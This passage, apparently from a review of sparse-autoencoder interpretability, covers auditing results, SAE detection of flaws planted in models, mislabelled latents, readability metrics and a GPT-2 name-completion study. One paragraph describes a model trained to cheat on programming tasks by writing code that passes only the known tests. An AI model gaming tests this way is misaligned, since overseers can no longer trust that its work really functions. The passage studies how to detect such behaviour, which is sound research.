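| Additional tool | Successful runs out of 16 |
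|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE latents | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Generated text openings | 15 |

The auditor sometimes had the right evidence and failed to use it. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the known tests. The SAE revealed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked the model general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking whether it cheated this way. A better auditor might make better use of the same latents.

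Hidden flaws that researchers have trained into a model may also be unusually easy to see in its activations. *Would this change your answer?* explains that after such training, the activations often contain concepts that are absent from the prompt, so an auditor can simply look for those concepts.

Natural mistakes are different because their cause is usually in the prompt. In one example from that study, the language model Gemma 3 misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one of 30. An SAE could well show latents for both the names and the range, but a list of active latents doesn't show that one caused the other. This may help explain why SAEs did not improve AI predictors' forecasts on such questions.

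There is less evidence about people. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants learned to use an SAE tool in a two-hour video call and then had 30 minutes to explore a classifier of news articles, looking for latents that were associated with its predictions and mistakes. All the participants used the tool, so the study can show how people work with latents, but not whether they would have found as much by reading the misclassified articles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, calls it an open challenge to make interpretability tools that give AI agents a large advantage.

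### Wrong and incomplete labels

The main danger of a readable list is that people will believe its descriptions when they are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The punctuation latent in the AI-text dataset had the description "statistical or numerical data and measurements". Someone who relied on that description would have looked for numbers and missed the full stops. The researchers found the real pattern by reading the texts on which the latent was active.

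An SAE's average readability score can hide this problem because, as Smith and colleagues point out, the usual average counts every latent equally, however often it is active. An SAE might have 990 readable latents, each active on 0.1% of tokens, and 10 unreadable ones, each active on half of them. By the usual average, 99% of its latents are readable. But a typical token activates about one readable latent and five unreadable ones, so most of what a person sees has no clear meaning. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting an average weighted by how often each latent is active.

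Correct labels can still leave out most of an activation. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the beach, Tom gave a book to". He trained an SAE on one layer's activations at the last token and identified 15 latents that were active mainly when a particular person was the recipient. The whole SAE explained 99.7% of the variance in the activations, but these 15 latents explained only 30.7%.

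Munigety chose only latents connected with names, so that figure isn't a limit on how much a person could interpret. Variance also isn't the same as information about a label, so the other 69% may or may not matter for a given task, and someone who read only the 15 names couldn't tell which.

The latents with the clearest labels were not the most important ones either. The latent for "Sid" was over 300 times as active when Sid was the recipient as when he was the giver, while the ratio for "Jane" was 19. Switching off the "Jane" latent weakened the model's preference for the right name more than three times as much as switching off the "Sid" latent. Among the ten latents Munigety tested, those with higher ratios tended to have smaller effects, though with so few latents this could be chance. When he switched off all 15 at once, the model still chose the right name in 98.4% of sentences.
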